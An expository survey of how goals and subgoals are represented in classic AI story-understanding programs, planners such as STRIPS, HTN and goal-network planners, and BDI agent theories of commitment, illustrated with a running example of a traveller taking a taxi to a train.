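Carbonell's program POLITICS read short news items and answered questions about them from the standpoint of an American conservative or liberal. It represented each ideology mainly as goal trees, which listed the goals of the countries involved and their relative importance. When the conservative version read that Congress was expected to approve the Panama Canal treaty, it identified a threat to two American goals, military strength and the ability to deter Russian aggression. It therefore recommended a vote against the treaty, explaining that Russia would try to take the canal to expand its military control, and that the United States should worry because Russia wanted to control the world. The liberal version used the same reasoning process with different trees, in which both countries' main goal was to maintain world peace, and humanitarian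 goals mattered more than a strong defence.

Carbonell's phrase "higher level goal" can mislead, because one goal can rank above another without the other serving it. In one of his stories, John and Bill are competing for Mary's attention at a party. John goes next door, telephones the host and says that Bill's house is on fire, and Bill rushes home. Saving the house matters more to Bill than courting Mary, but he was not courting Mary in order to save it. In the conservative's beliefs about defence and containment, by contrast, the less important goal is a means to the more important one.

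The program's rules allow substitutions at several levels. If Mary has taken the car, John can keep his goal and cycle to the bowling alley instead, which Carbonell treats as substituting one resource for another in much the same plan. Under a different rule, if someone blocks an actor's plan and there are other ways to reach the goal, the actor keeps the goal but modifies the plan or forms a new one, as long as that is easier than fighting the interference.

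Carbonell's report has a section on strategies "based on goal substitution", and he notes that the 1977 book discusses several types of goal substitution. His example is two boys arguing over who will ride their new bicycle. Johnny offers Billy a candy bar if Billy lets him ride, and Billy agrees. The general rule, strategy 7, applies when two actors' goals compete and one actor knows the other's goals. That actor should find another of his opponent's goals that is at least as important as the disputed one, and bring it about to persuade the opponent to pursue it instead.

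The rule compares the importance of two of Billy's goals, the ride and the candy. It doesn't include a higher goal that both might serve, such as having a pleasant afternoon, so someone who thinks such a goal must always exist would have to argue for it on other grounds. But the rule is also not a clear case of an agent replacing one goal with another. Billy must already have wanted candy for the offer to work, and the rule changes only which goal he "actively" pursues, so he may still want to ride the bicycle as much as before.

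Strategies 8 and 9, the dishonest versions of the bargain, support this. In strategy 8, Johnny takes the bicycle and never hands over the candy. Most children in Billy's place would want the bicycle back, but Billy would have no reason to if the deal had erased his wish to ride. In strategy 9, Billy eats the candy and then demands the bicycle. Carbonell says that Billy "re-establishes" his original goal, so he gave it up at most temporarily. Since the original goal survives the exchange, strategy 9 doesn't require a higher goal that survives it.

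Strategy 10 is an agreement in which both sides abandon their goals. Given the news that Congress had voted to fund the Trident submarine, the liberal version of POLITICS predicted that Russia would build more submarines and recommended negotiating an end to the arms race. On this view, both countries want military superiority, but continuing to compete for it could destroy the peace, which matters more to both. They therefore give up the goal of superiority to preserve peace. The rule does not require superiority to have been a means to peace.

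The rule requires each side to want the other not to reach its goal. The United States gives up being stronger than Russia in return for Russia doing the same. If the Americans sought superiority only so that nobody could dominate them, the agreement achieves that goal in another way, and they have merely changed their plan. If they also valued superiority for its own sake, they have sacrificed one goal to protect another. The program's recommendation would be the same in both cases.

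Carbonell adds that strategy 7 should not be used against a preservation goal. He argues that people rarely bargain away what they already have, even for something that may matter more to them. If he is right, it is hard to explain every exchange by how well each option serves a higher goal, since already having a thing should not by itself make it serve that goal better. But his example of someone who keeps his job while applying for a better one gives this claim only weak support. That person can pursue both goals at once and avoids the risk of ending up with neither job, so he isn't refusing a good exchange.

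In the clearest example of surviving higher goals in Carbonell's report, John wants to marry Susan, but they decide to live together instead. Marriage would have given John several things he wanted, including company and sex, and living together gives him most of these but not the legal and social status. Carbonell classes this as partial fulfilment, because John gets much of what made him want the marriage, and reserves "goal substitution" for a switch to a goal outside the original conflict. His classification therefore separates cases in which the old reasons carry over from cases in which the agent settles for something else he wants.

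### Do people organise actions this way?

Schank and Abelson meant their account to describe human understanding as well as to guide programs, so the reasons that Galambos and Black collected for actions in routine events are relevant to it. Some of these reasons lay outside the event, which Galambos and Black took as a sign that people store some actions at a more general level of memory than their knowledge of the specific event. Paying in a restaurant is a plausible example. A customer pays because people owe money for services they receive, and the same reason applies to paying for a haircut.

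Lytinen explains that scripts for visiting a doctor, visiting a lawyer and washing a car each held their own copy of waiting and paying. Schank later replaced them with structures that store the shared parts once, under a general heading for getting a service. Experiments by Bower, Black and Turner had suggested a need for this, because people who read about visits to a doctor and a dentist confused the two kinds of story and could not reliably recall which scenes the text had mentioned. A program that infers goals may therefore not find the purpose of an action stored with the event in which the action occurs. For example, it may find how to pay in its knowledge of restaurants and why to pay somewhere else.

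These findings concern how people remember and explain events afterwards. It is harder to establish whether readers construct chains of goals *while* reading. Smith and Collins, in *Use of Goal-Plan Knowledge In Understanding Stories*, observed that researchers increasingly agreed that readers do, although there was relatively little experimental evidence. To provide some, they timed people reading five-line stories one sentence at a time.

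Lytinen describes two experiments by Seifert and her colleagues that tested a more ambitious claim, that readers store stories under abstract patterns of goals and plans. In one story, a professor refuses his student new equipment until the student has decided to leave. In another, a man puts off marrying his secretary until she is engaged to someone else. Both men use a plan for preventing a loss after the loss has happened. If this shared pattern connected the stories in memory, responding to a sentence from one should have made readers respond faster to a sentence from the other. It made a significant difference only when the experimenters told people to think about the theme as they read. So people can use such patterns when they have a reason to look for them, but apparently don't do so automatically. The experiments don't show whether readers automatically infer a single character's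 goals, which is a much smaller task.

### Is the taxonomy more than a list?

One might object that the seven forms of goal are just a list, since one can't tell from their letters why there should be seven or how to decide whether a new kind of goal deserves its own. Schank expected that "a very small number of goals and planboxes" would be enough to define the plans people use, but a later expansion of the taxonomy has fifteen types of goal and fifteen dimensions for describing them. Schank had earlier hoped to build the meaning of every sentence from a small set of basic actions, and that set had a similar history. Lytinen wrote almost twenty years later that no one seemed to take seriously the idea that so few elements could be enough.

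According to Lytinen, Schank and Abelson grouped goals by a practical criterion, the inferences that a program could draw from them, as Schank had done with actions. Knowing a fact, reaching a place and controlling an object belong together because a character can pursue any of them by asking, bargaining or threatening. Satisfaction goals belong together because they recur, so a program given a story about Willa's dinner can predict that she will be hungry again tomorrow. Carbonell's advice not to bargain over preservation goals is an inference of the same sort. If Billy had been sitting on the bicycle when Johnny made his offer, the program would have predicted that Billy would refuse.

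This answers the complaint that the categories are arbitrary, but it does not limit their number, since any new category that supports a useful inference could be added on the same grounds. The letters also do not show which goals an agent would give up once the reason for them was gone. If a strong defence is labelled a preservation goal, a program can infer that its holder will be reluctant to trade it away, but not whether he would still want it if communism disappeared.

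## Goals as states and goals as tasks in planning programs

Wilensky's PAM had to infer Willa's goal from her actions, whereas a planning program takes a goal from the user and works out the actions. The user can express the goal as a state of affairs ("be at the station") or as a task ("go to the station"). These mean nearly the same thing in English, but they require different planners, which differ in what they treat as a goal and what they treat as a plan.

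### A goal as a condition

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planner for a robot that had to rearrange objects and find its way around. The planner represents the world as a set of logical statements. Its goal is another statement, which it has reached when it can prove that statement from the set. It changes the world model by applying operators. Each operator has preconditions that must hold before it applies, a list of statements it adds, and a list of statements it deletes. Anything on neither list stays the same, so the programmer need not state that a traveller still has her ticket after a walk.

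Her trip to the train needs four operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the corner | at home | at the corner | at home |
| Hail a taxi | at the corner | in a taxi | at the corner |
| Ride to the station | in a taxi | at the station | in a taxi |
| Board the train | at the station, has a ticket | on the train | at the station |

She starts at home with a ticket, and the goal is "on the train". The planner reasons backwards, as the traveller did, but does so by searching the lists of what each operator adds. Boarding adds "on the train", so the preconditions of boarding go to the front of the planner's list of goals. The same step, repeated, gives a chain in which each arrow means "is needed for":

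at home → at the corner → in a taxi → at the station → on the train

"At home" already holds, so the planner applies the walk operator. That makes "at the corner" true, so the planner can apply the operators for hailing, then riding, then boarding. The plan is these four operators in order.

In STRIPS, then, goals are conditions and plans are made of operators. Every subgoal is the precondition of some step, and its place in the list shows what it is for. If the traveller's friend has already dropped her at the station, the planner finds the preconditions of boarding true and returns a one-step plan without the taxi, so the input doesn't need to mark the taxi as optional.

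A goal stated as a condition leaves open everything the condition does not mention. In an example from Nilsson and Fikes, the robot is at *a*, object *B* is at *b* and object *C* is at *c*. The goal is for *B* to be at *k* and *C* to be anywhere except *c*. The planner plans for the robot to go to *c* and push *C* away, but does not choose a destination at first. The robot must be at *b* to push *B*, so the planner chooses *b* as the destination for *C*. Pushing *C* there also puts the robot where it needs to be to push *B*.

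A planner's freedom to choose how to reach a goal state is unwelcome when the user cares how it is reached. If a visitor wants to ride in a black cab, a planner with the goal "at the station" and an operator for taking the bus could achieve its goal without giving the visitor that ride.

### A goal as a task

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning lets the user ask for an activity. *UMCP* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives it a formal semantics and an algorithm, and proves the algorithm sound and complete. The planner accepts three kinds of task: goal tasks, which are conditions to make true; primitive tasks, which the agent can carry out directly; and compound tasks, which are activities made up of other tasks. Having a house is a goal task and building a house is a compound task. Buying a house would achieve the first but not the second. A round trip to New York is hard to express as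 a condition because the traveller ends up where she began.

The planner's knowledge of how to do things is in its methods. A method pairs a task with a network of smaller tasks, along with constraints on their order and on what must be true before, after or between them. The planner picks a task that isn't primitive, replaces it with the contents of one of its methods, deals with any conflicts, and repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. For the train, the programmer might write two methods:

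catch the train = go to the station, then board the train

go to the station = walk to the corner, then hail a taxi, then ride to the station

Two replacements turn "catch the train" into the same four actions that STRIPS produced. The planner did not have to derive that taxis lead to stations, because the programmer had already written that into a method. Supplying such knowledge in advance is much of the appeal of task decomposition. Erol and colleagues observe that most practical work on planning systems in the preceding fifteen years had used this approach, while theorists mostly studied STRIPS.

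But suppose again that the friend has dropped the traveller at the station. The only method for "go to the station" starts with a walk from home, and she isn't at home, so the planner reports failure when all she has to do is board. If the programmer had written the walk so that it could start anywhere, the plan would have her leave the station, walk to the corner and take a taxi back. A human reader can see what the task is for from the words "go to the station", but the planner uses them only as a label for looking up methods. The task has no condition that the planner can compare with the state of the world, so the planner cannot find that the task's purpose is already met.

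The programmer can fix this case by adding a method that does nothing if the traveller is already at the station. Shivashankar, Kuter and Nau (2011), in *Hierarchical Goal Network Planning*, list such extra methods among several problems caused by the mismatch between tasks and goals. A more serious problem arises when the user wants two things at once. Suppose the traveller wants to be at the station with cash for a wedding present, and the programmer turns this into the tasks "withdraw cash" and "go to the station". If the traveller pays the driver with the cash, she completes both tasks but misses the goal. Conversely, one method may achieve several things. If it always makes three facts true, the programmer needs a separately named task for each combination that someone might want, seven in all.

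Even experts can easily make these mistakes. In 2000 the organisers of the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, a well-known HTN planner, because an error in its team's version of the card game Freecell sometimes led it to return plans that did not solve the game. Nau, one of the three who report this, helped design both SHOP and the 1994 formalism. He and his co-authors originally saw the separation of tasks from goals as an advantage because it let HTN planning express more than classical planning could.

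Task networks can include conditions. A goal task in the 1994 formalism has one, and the planner may use an empty plan if the condition already holds. Otherwise, as Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning*, the planner can achieve a goal task only through the methods attached to it. The condition rules out plans that end in the wrong state but does not help the planner find others.

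A programmer could also attach conditions to the compound tasks. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) surveys planners that allow this. In its example, the task of moving an object has the effect that the object is at its destination, and its method is to pick the object up and put it down. What such a declaration guarantees depends on the rule that connects it to the methods. The weakest rule in the survey requires only that some step of the method have the declared effect. "Go to the station" could then declare the effect "at the station" even if its method ended with boarding the train, which makes that statement false again. Stricter rules give the programmer more protection. But none of the rules in the survey makes it decidable in general whether a planning problem has a solution.

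### Goals that break down into goals

Hierarchical goal networks keep the methods of hierarchical task networks but replace the tasks inside them with conditions to make true. Each method has preconditions and a sequence of subgoals, the last of which is the goal the method achieves. To reach a goal, the planner may use any method or action that makes at least one part of the goal true and no part false. The programmer therefore doesn't have to label each method with the task it serves.

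The algorithm in the 2012 paper, GDP, keeps a list of goals and looks at the one in front. If that goal holds, GDP removes it. Otherwise GDP chooses a relevant action and applies it, or chooses a relevant method and puts its subgoals at the front of the list. The traveller's two methods become:

to be on the train: be at the station, then be on the train

to be at the station: be at the corner, then be in a taxi, then be at the station

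If she starts at home, GDP uses both methods and arrives at the usual four actions. If she is already at the station, GDP needs no special case from the programmer. It uses the first method, finds that "be at the station" holds, crosses off that goal and has her board.

Shivashankar and colleagues compared GDP with SHOP2, SHOP's successor, in five domains. GDP's domain descriptions were on average about half as long, and its planning times and plan lengths were about as good. A route-finding test, also reported in *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy* (Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, 2013), shows a further use for conditions. The planner had to find a way between three cities with 10 to 100 locations each. GDP had a single method, which was to reach a place by first reaching a neighbouring one. SHOP2 needed three, including one for when the traveller had already arrived.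 With so little guidance, both planners solved only the smallest problems. A version of GDP that also estimated how far each option was from its subgoals solved all the problems quickly. Such estimates are possible because GDP's subgoals are conditions, and a planner can measure how far a state is from meeting a condition but not how far it is from a task name.

GDP checks only whether the first remaining goal is already met. Suppose a method for reaching the station lists the goals "have cash, be in a taxi, be at the station", and the nearest cash machine is inside the station. Once the traveller has walked there and withdrawn her money, she has reached her destination. But "be in a taxi" now comes before "be at the station", so GDP doesn't yet check the final goal and can have her hail a taxi outside and ride back to the station.

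### Why agents ran on procedures

A planner can finish its plan before any action begins, but a robot or a control program often has to act while the world changes. Many of these are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs built from beliefs, goals and the plans they have committed to. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two aspects of a goal in such a program: a declarative aspect, which describes the state the agent seeks, and a procedural aspect, which is a set of plans the agent can run to reach that state.

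The agent languages of the time mostly represented goals only as procedures. In BDI systems such as PRS and JACK, a goal was an event that triggered plans from a library, and in the language 3APL it was a procedure. Winikoff and colleagues give speed as the reason, since an agent that looks up a ready-made plan avoids lengthy deliberation. They see a second merit in procedures, which is that the agent has at least some way of pursuing a goal that comes with plans. By contrast, an agent can hold the condition "it is not raining" as a goal although it can do nothing about the weather.

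An agent that represents a goal only as a task, without a condition that defines success, cannot check whether it has succeeded, whether success has become impossible, or whether two of its goals interfere. PRS was a partial exception. According to Braubach and Pokahr in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, before starting a plan, PRS tested whether the goal already held, even though it kept no lasting representation of the goal.

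Winikoff and colleagues propose a construct with both aspects:

Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*)

The agent tries to achieve condition *s* with the plans in *P* and gives up if condition *f* becomes true. If *s* or *f* holds at the start, it does nothing. Otherwise it runs a plan from *P* and stops as soon as either condition holds. If the plan ends before either holds, it tries again.

They illustrate this with a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. Here *s* is "at food" and *f* is "there is no food". When someone moves the chair, the plan fails but the goal remains, so the cat finds another route by way of a shelf. If it finds food on the shelf, it has reached its goal before finishing the plan, so it eats there. If someone moves the food instead of the chair, the cat completes its original plan and ends up on an empty table, which a purely procedural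 cat would count as a success.

The construct also handles the case of the traveller and the cash machine. Each goal adds its two conditions to a set that the interpreter checks while it runs the plan, and the goals nested inside that plan inherit the set. If "at the station" became true while she was fetching the money, the interpreter would abandon the rest of the plan, including the taxi. BDI agents need some mechanism of this kind to drop or keep subgoals, though how they should do so in general is a broader question.

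Conditions also let an agent compare goals. Winikoff and colleagues define the subgoals that *must* arise in pursuing a goal and those that *may*. For steps in sequence, both sets include the subgoals of every step. For alternative plans, a subgoal must arise only if it belongs to all of them, and may arise if it belongs to any. Suppose the taxi plan has the subgoals "have money" and "be in a taxi", and the bus plan has "have money" and "be at the bus stop". The traveller must have money and may need any of the three. A goal of spending her last coins on flowers therefore conflicts with reaching the station whichever plan she picks, while a goal of avoiding taxis conflicts only with the taxi plan. Shared subgoals can also help. If driving to the beach and driving to the garage both require petrol, she can stop once for both.

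### One definition for both

By 2008 agent languages had goals to achieve a state, to maintain one, to find something out and to perform an action. van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, looked for a definition that would cover them all. Their answer is that a goal represents "preferred progressions" of a system, that is, ways for events to unfold, which the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. A progression includes both the states that the system passes through and the actions that lead from one to the next, so the definition has room for conditions and tasks alike. In temporal logic, where ◇ means "at some time" and □ means "always", the main types are:

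- achieve φ: ◇φ
- maintain φ: □φ
- perform action *a*: ◇done(*a*)
- find out whether φ: ◇(the agent believes φ, or believes not-φ)

They also argue that a procedural goal differs from a plan, although earlier work had often equated the two. An agent whose goal is to do either *a* or *b* still needs a plan that settles which to do. Similarly, the visitor's wish to ride in a black cab is a goal to do something, but it leaves open where he hails the cab and where he goes in it.

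Braubach and Pokahr object to the requirement of effort, because people want their football team to win even though they can do nothing about it. The traveller's hope that the rail strike would end is another example. Whether such a hope counts as a goal is partly a question of definition, but storing it in a program has some use, because the agent can then at least avoid working against it.

### Do goals and tasks differ in kind?

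There is a good case that goals as states and goals as tasks differ only in what the program can inspect. Shivashankar and colleagues show how to translate goal networks into task networks with totally ordered tasks, and back, in polynomial time. To turn a goal into a task, the programmer writes one method that does nothing if the condition holds, and others that take a relevant step and then call the task again. To turn a task into a goal, the programmer adds a fact, "this task is finished", and an operator that makes it true once the subtasks are done. A translated problem has a solution exactly when the original has one.

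Others have used much the same device. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues model a goal to perform something as a goal to achieve the condition that its plan has succeeded. De Silva's *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes* (2017) translates task networks into BDI agents that record every action they execute, so that they can check whether all the actions in a task have occurred. If a record of completion is enough to turn a task into a condition, the difference between goals as tasks and goals as states seems to be only a matter of what the agent records.

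The opposing argument is that the new condition still describes what the agent has done. "Going to the station is finished" becomes true when the traveller has gone through the steps of some method. If her friend drives her there, "at the station" is true but "finished" is still false. The program can now check whether the task was done, but this check does not cover what the task was for. Similarly, giving someone a house does not make "she has built a house" true. Some goals are about how the world is and others are about what the agent does, and changing the notation does not turn one kind into the other.

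The second answer seems right about goals, though the first seems right about much of programming. The task "ride in a cab" accurately states the visitor's goal. For the traveller, it is a plan that somebody entered as a goal, and the program goes wrong because nobody wrote down the condition the ride was meant to achieve.

Writing the goal as a condition helps a program record what each step is for, but not why the user wants the goal. If she types "on the train", STRIPS records that she takes the taxi to reach the station and goes to the station to board the train, but not why she wants to be on the train.

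## How BDI agents hold and drop goals that serve other goals

A BDI agent acts while the world changes, so it needs rules for when to drop a goal. The traveller should not give up on a taxi just because the first driver ignores her, but she should stop hailing taxis once her friend has driven her to the station.

### Plans as commitments

BDI agents draw heavily on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 theory of intention. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned it into a design for an agent program. They start from the fact that thinking takes time. If an agent worked out its best action afresh at every moment, the world could change before it finished. Having a plan saves some of this thinking. By "plan" they mean one the agent has adopted, as opposed to the recipes in its plan library, which are beliefs about what would work.

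An adopted plan is usually partial. Someone may decide to pick up a book at the bookshop but leave open which way to walk and which credit card to use. She cannot foresee everything that will bear on those choices, so settling them early would often waste effort. But she must settle them in time, a requirement that Bratman and colleagues call means-end coherence. Agents therefore adopt subgoals gradually, as they work out how to carry out earlier commitments. The traveller may decide on Monday to attend the wedding, decide on Thursday to take the 11.05, and not decide to take a taxi until reaching the kerb.

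Plans also limit what the agent has to consider. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan to buy it that leaves the payment method open, since the agent could pay by card. In the 1988 design, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's plans before the agent weighs the others. An agent that has decided little about how to achieve its goals therefore has more options left to weigh.

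This design works only if plans are reasonably stable, but the agent makes them with incomplete information and must sometimes reconsider them. The design therefore includes a "filter override", a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it conflicts with a plan. If these conditions are too easy to meet, the agent deliberates constantly, and if they are too strict, it misses important changes.

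When a plan becomes unworkable, the agent's response depends on what the plan was for. If it was a means to an intended end, the larger plan now has a gap, and the agent looks for something to fill it. For example, a traveller who can't find a taxi looks up the bus. If the plan was not a means to any intended end, it presumably still served some desire, and that desire may lead the agent to deliberate again when an opportunity arises.

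### Intended means and foreseen side effects

An agent that looks for new means whenever a plan fails must know which results of its actions were means. Bratman's best-known example, quoted at length in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, concerns two bomber pilots who both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to do so by bombing a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant. He knows that the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, and after much worry he decides that the gain outweighs this harm. On the commonsense view, Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means, while Strategic Bomber only expects them as a side effect. Bratman is mainly interested in the psychology behind this distinction, not in whether it makes a moral difference.

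We can tell the two apart by the role plans play in reasoning. Suppose both pilots learn that the children will be away on the day of the raid. Terror Bomber has to find another day or another target, because his plan depends on killing the children. Strategic Bomber flies the same route and feels less guilty about it.

In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci objects that the story underspecifies the pilots' psychologies. If both have the same beliefs about what would weaken the enemy, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children, and that choice may explain why he seems worse. This is a strong objection to using the case to support a moral principle. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between means and side effects, because the two pilots would still respond differently if the children were absent.

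A formal theory can easily treat the expected side effects of a goal as goals themselves. If an agent's goals included everything it believed must accompany them, a patient who wanted a filling and believed that fillings always hurt would have pain as a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991) avoid this result in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. In their logic, something is a goal only if it holds in all of the agent's "goal worlds", the possible worlds that represent what it wants. These can include worlds that the agent does not believe possible. If the filling is painless in one of them, the patient has the filling as a goal but not the pain.

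### A goal with its reason attached

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal, and let it hold one goal relative to another. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of their central definition, the persistent goal:

PGOAL(*x*, *p*, *q*) = BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*) ∧ UNTIL([BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, ¬*q*)], GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*))

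The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the agent, *p* is the condition it wants to bring about, and *q* is its reason for wanting *p*.
- BEL(*x*, …) means that *x* believes something, and GOAL(*x*, …) that *x* has it as a goal.
- ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".
- ◇*p* means that *p* is true now or at some later time, and □¬*p* that *p* is false from now on.
- UNTIL(*a*, *b*) means that *b* stays true until *a* becomes true.

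The agent believes that *p* is false, wants it to be true at some time, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds. Without the condition on *q*, the agent is what Levesque and colleagues call "fanatically" committed, since it drops the goal only when it believes that *p* is true or never will be.

To express "I want this only for the sake of that", the theorist puts another goal in the place of *q*:

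PGOAL(traveller, in a taxi, GOAL(traveller, ◇ at the station))

A traveller may take a taxi to reach the station, where she wants to catch a train to her cousin's wedding. If her cousin calls off the wedding, she loses her reason to catch the train, then her reason to reach the station, and finally her reason to take the taxi. At each step she needs to check only the next goal up.

But the formula is weaker than the English phrase. UNTIL sets a minimum time for keeping the goal. Once the traveller believes that her reason for wanting a taxi no longer holds, she may stop wanting one, but the definition doesn't require her to. The theory would need a further rule, that the goal ends when its reason does, to capture the word "only".

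The theorist must also choose the reason carefully. Levesque and colleagues intend an agent to be free to drop a goal once it has achieved a higher one. But ◇p is true even if p is already true, and Rao and Georgeff point out that in Cohen and Levesque's theory an agent has as a goal whatever it believes. A traveller whose friend has just dropped her at the station believes "◇ at the station", so she still has it as a goal and still has her reason for taking the taxi. The theorist can avoid this by making the reason her *persistent* goal of being at the station, which she can have only while she believes that she is not there.

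Dropping a goal is harder when someone else is relying on it. Levesque and colleagues consider two drivers in convoy, where one leads until the other knows the way home. If the leader realises he is lost, he can no longer have the goal of leading, but he should not simply speed away. Under a joint commitment, he acquires a new goal of making the failure known to both drivers. Their definition of joint commitment does not supply a similar new goal when one party learns that the reason for the original goal has lapsed. Suppose the traveller and her friend are jointly committed to the lift for the sake of the wedding, and she alone hears that the wedding is off. By the definition, she must go on wanting the lift until they both know the wedding is off.

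### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Cohen and Levesque build intentions out of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff instead treat intention as a separate attitude, so that a designer can choose how long it should last. They picture the future as a tree of possible courses of events. A condition is "inevitable" if it holds on every branch and "optional" if it holds on at least one. An agent that intends φ to come about inevitably keeps that intention until the following becomes true:

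- blind commitment: BEL(φ)
- single-minded commitment: BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)
- open-minded commitment: BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)

A blindly committed agent gives up only when it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also give up when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent when it no longer has φ as a goal. For the traveller who intends to get a taxi, the strategies compare as follows:

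| Event | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets into a taxi | Free to drop | Free to drop | Free to drop |
| Every taxi driver goes on strike for the day | Must keep | Free to drop | Free to drop |
| Her cousin calls off the wedding, and she no longer wants a taxi | Must keep | Must keep | Free to drop |

During the strike, the open-minded agent can drop its goal of taking a taxi because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable.

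Only open-minded commitment suits a goal that the agent wants for the sake of another. But its rule does not explain why the traveller stops wanting a taxi when the wedding is off. Cohen and Levesque's reason clause does, by linking the goal to the reason for it. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent with such a clause as open-minded about both means and ends, and as having true beliefs.

They are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. It can change its ends, but does not reconsider a means once it has committed to one. Taken literally, this means the traveller could give up the wedding but would still have to take the taxi, because the rule for means does not mention the end they serve.

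### When the shop has no soda

Suppose an agent wants to quench her thirst and goes to a shop to buy a can of soda. The soda has sold out, but there is bottled water. She should buy the water, but *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) shows that two existing kinds of agent could fail to buy it.

An agent written in AgentSpeak, a widely cited BDI language, may drop an entire intention when it cannot take the next step. For example, an agent who tries to buy soda to quench her thirst, but can't, may give up both goals and stay thirsty.

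An agent written in CANPLAN makes the opposite mistake. CANPLAN extends CAN, the language of Winikoff and colleagues, and uses their construct Goal(success condition, program, failure condition). Here the success condition is "she has soda", and the failure condition might be "nobody makes soda any more". Neither is true in the shop, so CANPLAN restarts the goal whenever its program gets stuck, and the agent may wait indefinitely for a delivery. She wanted soda only to quench her thirst. Such persistence may suit that top goal, but not the goal of having soda.

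Sardina and Padgham's own language, CANPLAN2, changes the rules for getting stuck. Each plan in the agent's library has a context condition, which she must believe before she can use the plan. When she takes up a goal, she picks one usable plan and keeps the rest in reserve. The notation for this is

*P*₁ ▷ *P*₂

which means "run *P*₁, and turn to *P*₂ only if *P*₁ fails". The agent abandons a stuck *P*₁ only if something in *P*₂ can take a step now. Otherwise she waits, since she has nothing better to do.

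Suppose that her library has two plans for quenching thirst, one through soda and one through water, and that the plan for buying soda has the context condition "the shop has soda". She then proceeds as follows:

1. She adopts the goal of not being thirsty, picks the soda plan and keeps the water plan in reserve.
2. The soda plan gives her the subgoal of having soda. She believes that the shop has some, so she walks there.
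3. She sees the empty shelf and cannot take a can. Her plan for buying soda is stuck.
4. She restarts the soda subgoal from its original list of plans. She no longer believes that the shop has soda, so she can use none of them, and now the whole subgoal is stuck.
5. The water plan can take a step. She drops the soda subgoal, buys water and drinks it.

The crucial change is in step 4. A CANPLAN agent can keep restarting the soda subgoal, so the subgoal never counts as stuck and the agent never reaches the water. A CANPLAN2 agent restarts a goal only if it has moved on from the goal's original list of plans, so the goal gets stuck when no plan on that list is usable.

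This depends on well-chosen context conditions. If the condition for buying soda were only "the shop is open", the agent could select the plan, fail to find a can, restart, and select the same plan again. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that an agent may overcommit if it always has a plan that it can start but that never achieves the goal. A programmer could prevent this by recording failed attempts, which the basic rules do not do.

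Three results about commitment have been proved for CANPLAN2. The first is that if an agent starts with no declarative goal (one with a stated success condition) that she believes has been achieved or has failed, she will have none at the end of any cycle of acting and updating her beliefs. Suppose she is thirsty and is going to the shop for a soda. If a stranger gives her a glass of water on the way and her thirst goes, she drops the goal of quenching her thirst, and with it the subgoal of getting a soda.

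An agent's current approach to a goal is stuck only if her approach to every subgoal beneath it is also stuck and none of those subgoals has a usable alternative. The exception is a subgoal inside a lookahead plan, because the agent abandons the whole plan if it has no solution. She therefore tries the smallest repair first. If the shop has soda but its card machine is broken, she tries cash before she considers water.

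Finally, Sardina and Padgham list every reason for which an agent can drop a declarative goal:

- she believes that she has achieved it
- its failure condition has become true
- a higher goal has succeeded or failed
- she is stuck on it with no alternative, but has another way to reach a higher goal
- it belongs to a lookahead plan that has no solution

They call this commitment "flexible single-minded" and place it between single-minded and open-minded commitment.

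In CANPLAN2, a subgoal's place in the program shows what it is for, so no separate reason clause is needed. The soda subgoal sits inside the program for quenching thirst and ends when that program ends, whereas Cohen and Levesque's definition only permits the agent to drop it. But the subgoal's place is the only record of its purpose. If the agent also wanted the can for an art project, the programmer would have to enter that as a separate goal, or she would stop pursuing the can as soon as she had drunk the water.

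### Subgoals that lapse with their parents

Khan and Lespérance, in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, obtain a similar dependence without nesting one program inside another. Their agent has a list of goals in order of priority. When it adopts a subgoal, it adds a new entry that combines the subgoal with its parent. In their example, an agent believes that working hard is a way to be rich, and that being energetic is a way to work hard:

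| Priority | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Always be rich |
| 1 | Get a PhD |
| 2 | Always be happy |
| 3 | Always be rich and always work hard |
| 4 | Always be rich, always work hard and always be energetic |

The agent drops a goal by clearing every entry that implies it. If she gives up working hard, she clears entries 3 and 4, so she no longer has the goal of being energetic but still wants to be rich. If she gives up being rich, she clears 0, 3 and 4. Khan and Lespérance prove that, except for outcomes that are inevitable anyway, dropping a parent goal removes its subgoals, while dropping a subgoal leaves the parent in place.

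This definition of a subgoal allows only one parent goal, so it does not fit a traveller who wants a taxi both to reach the station and to make a private telephone call. She should keep wanting the taxi as long as either purpose remains.

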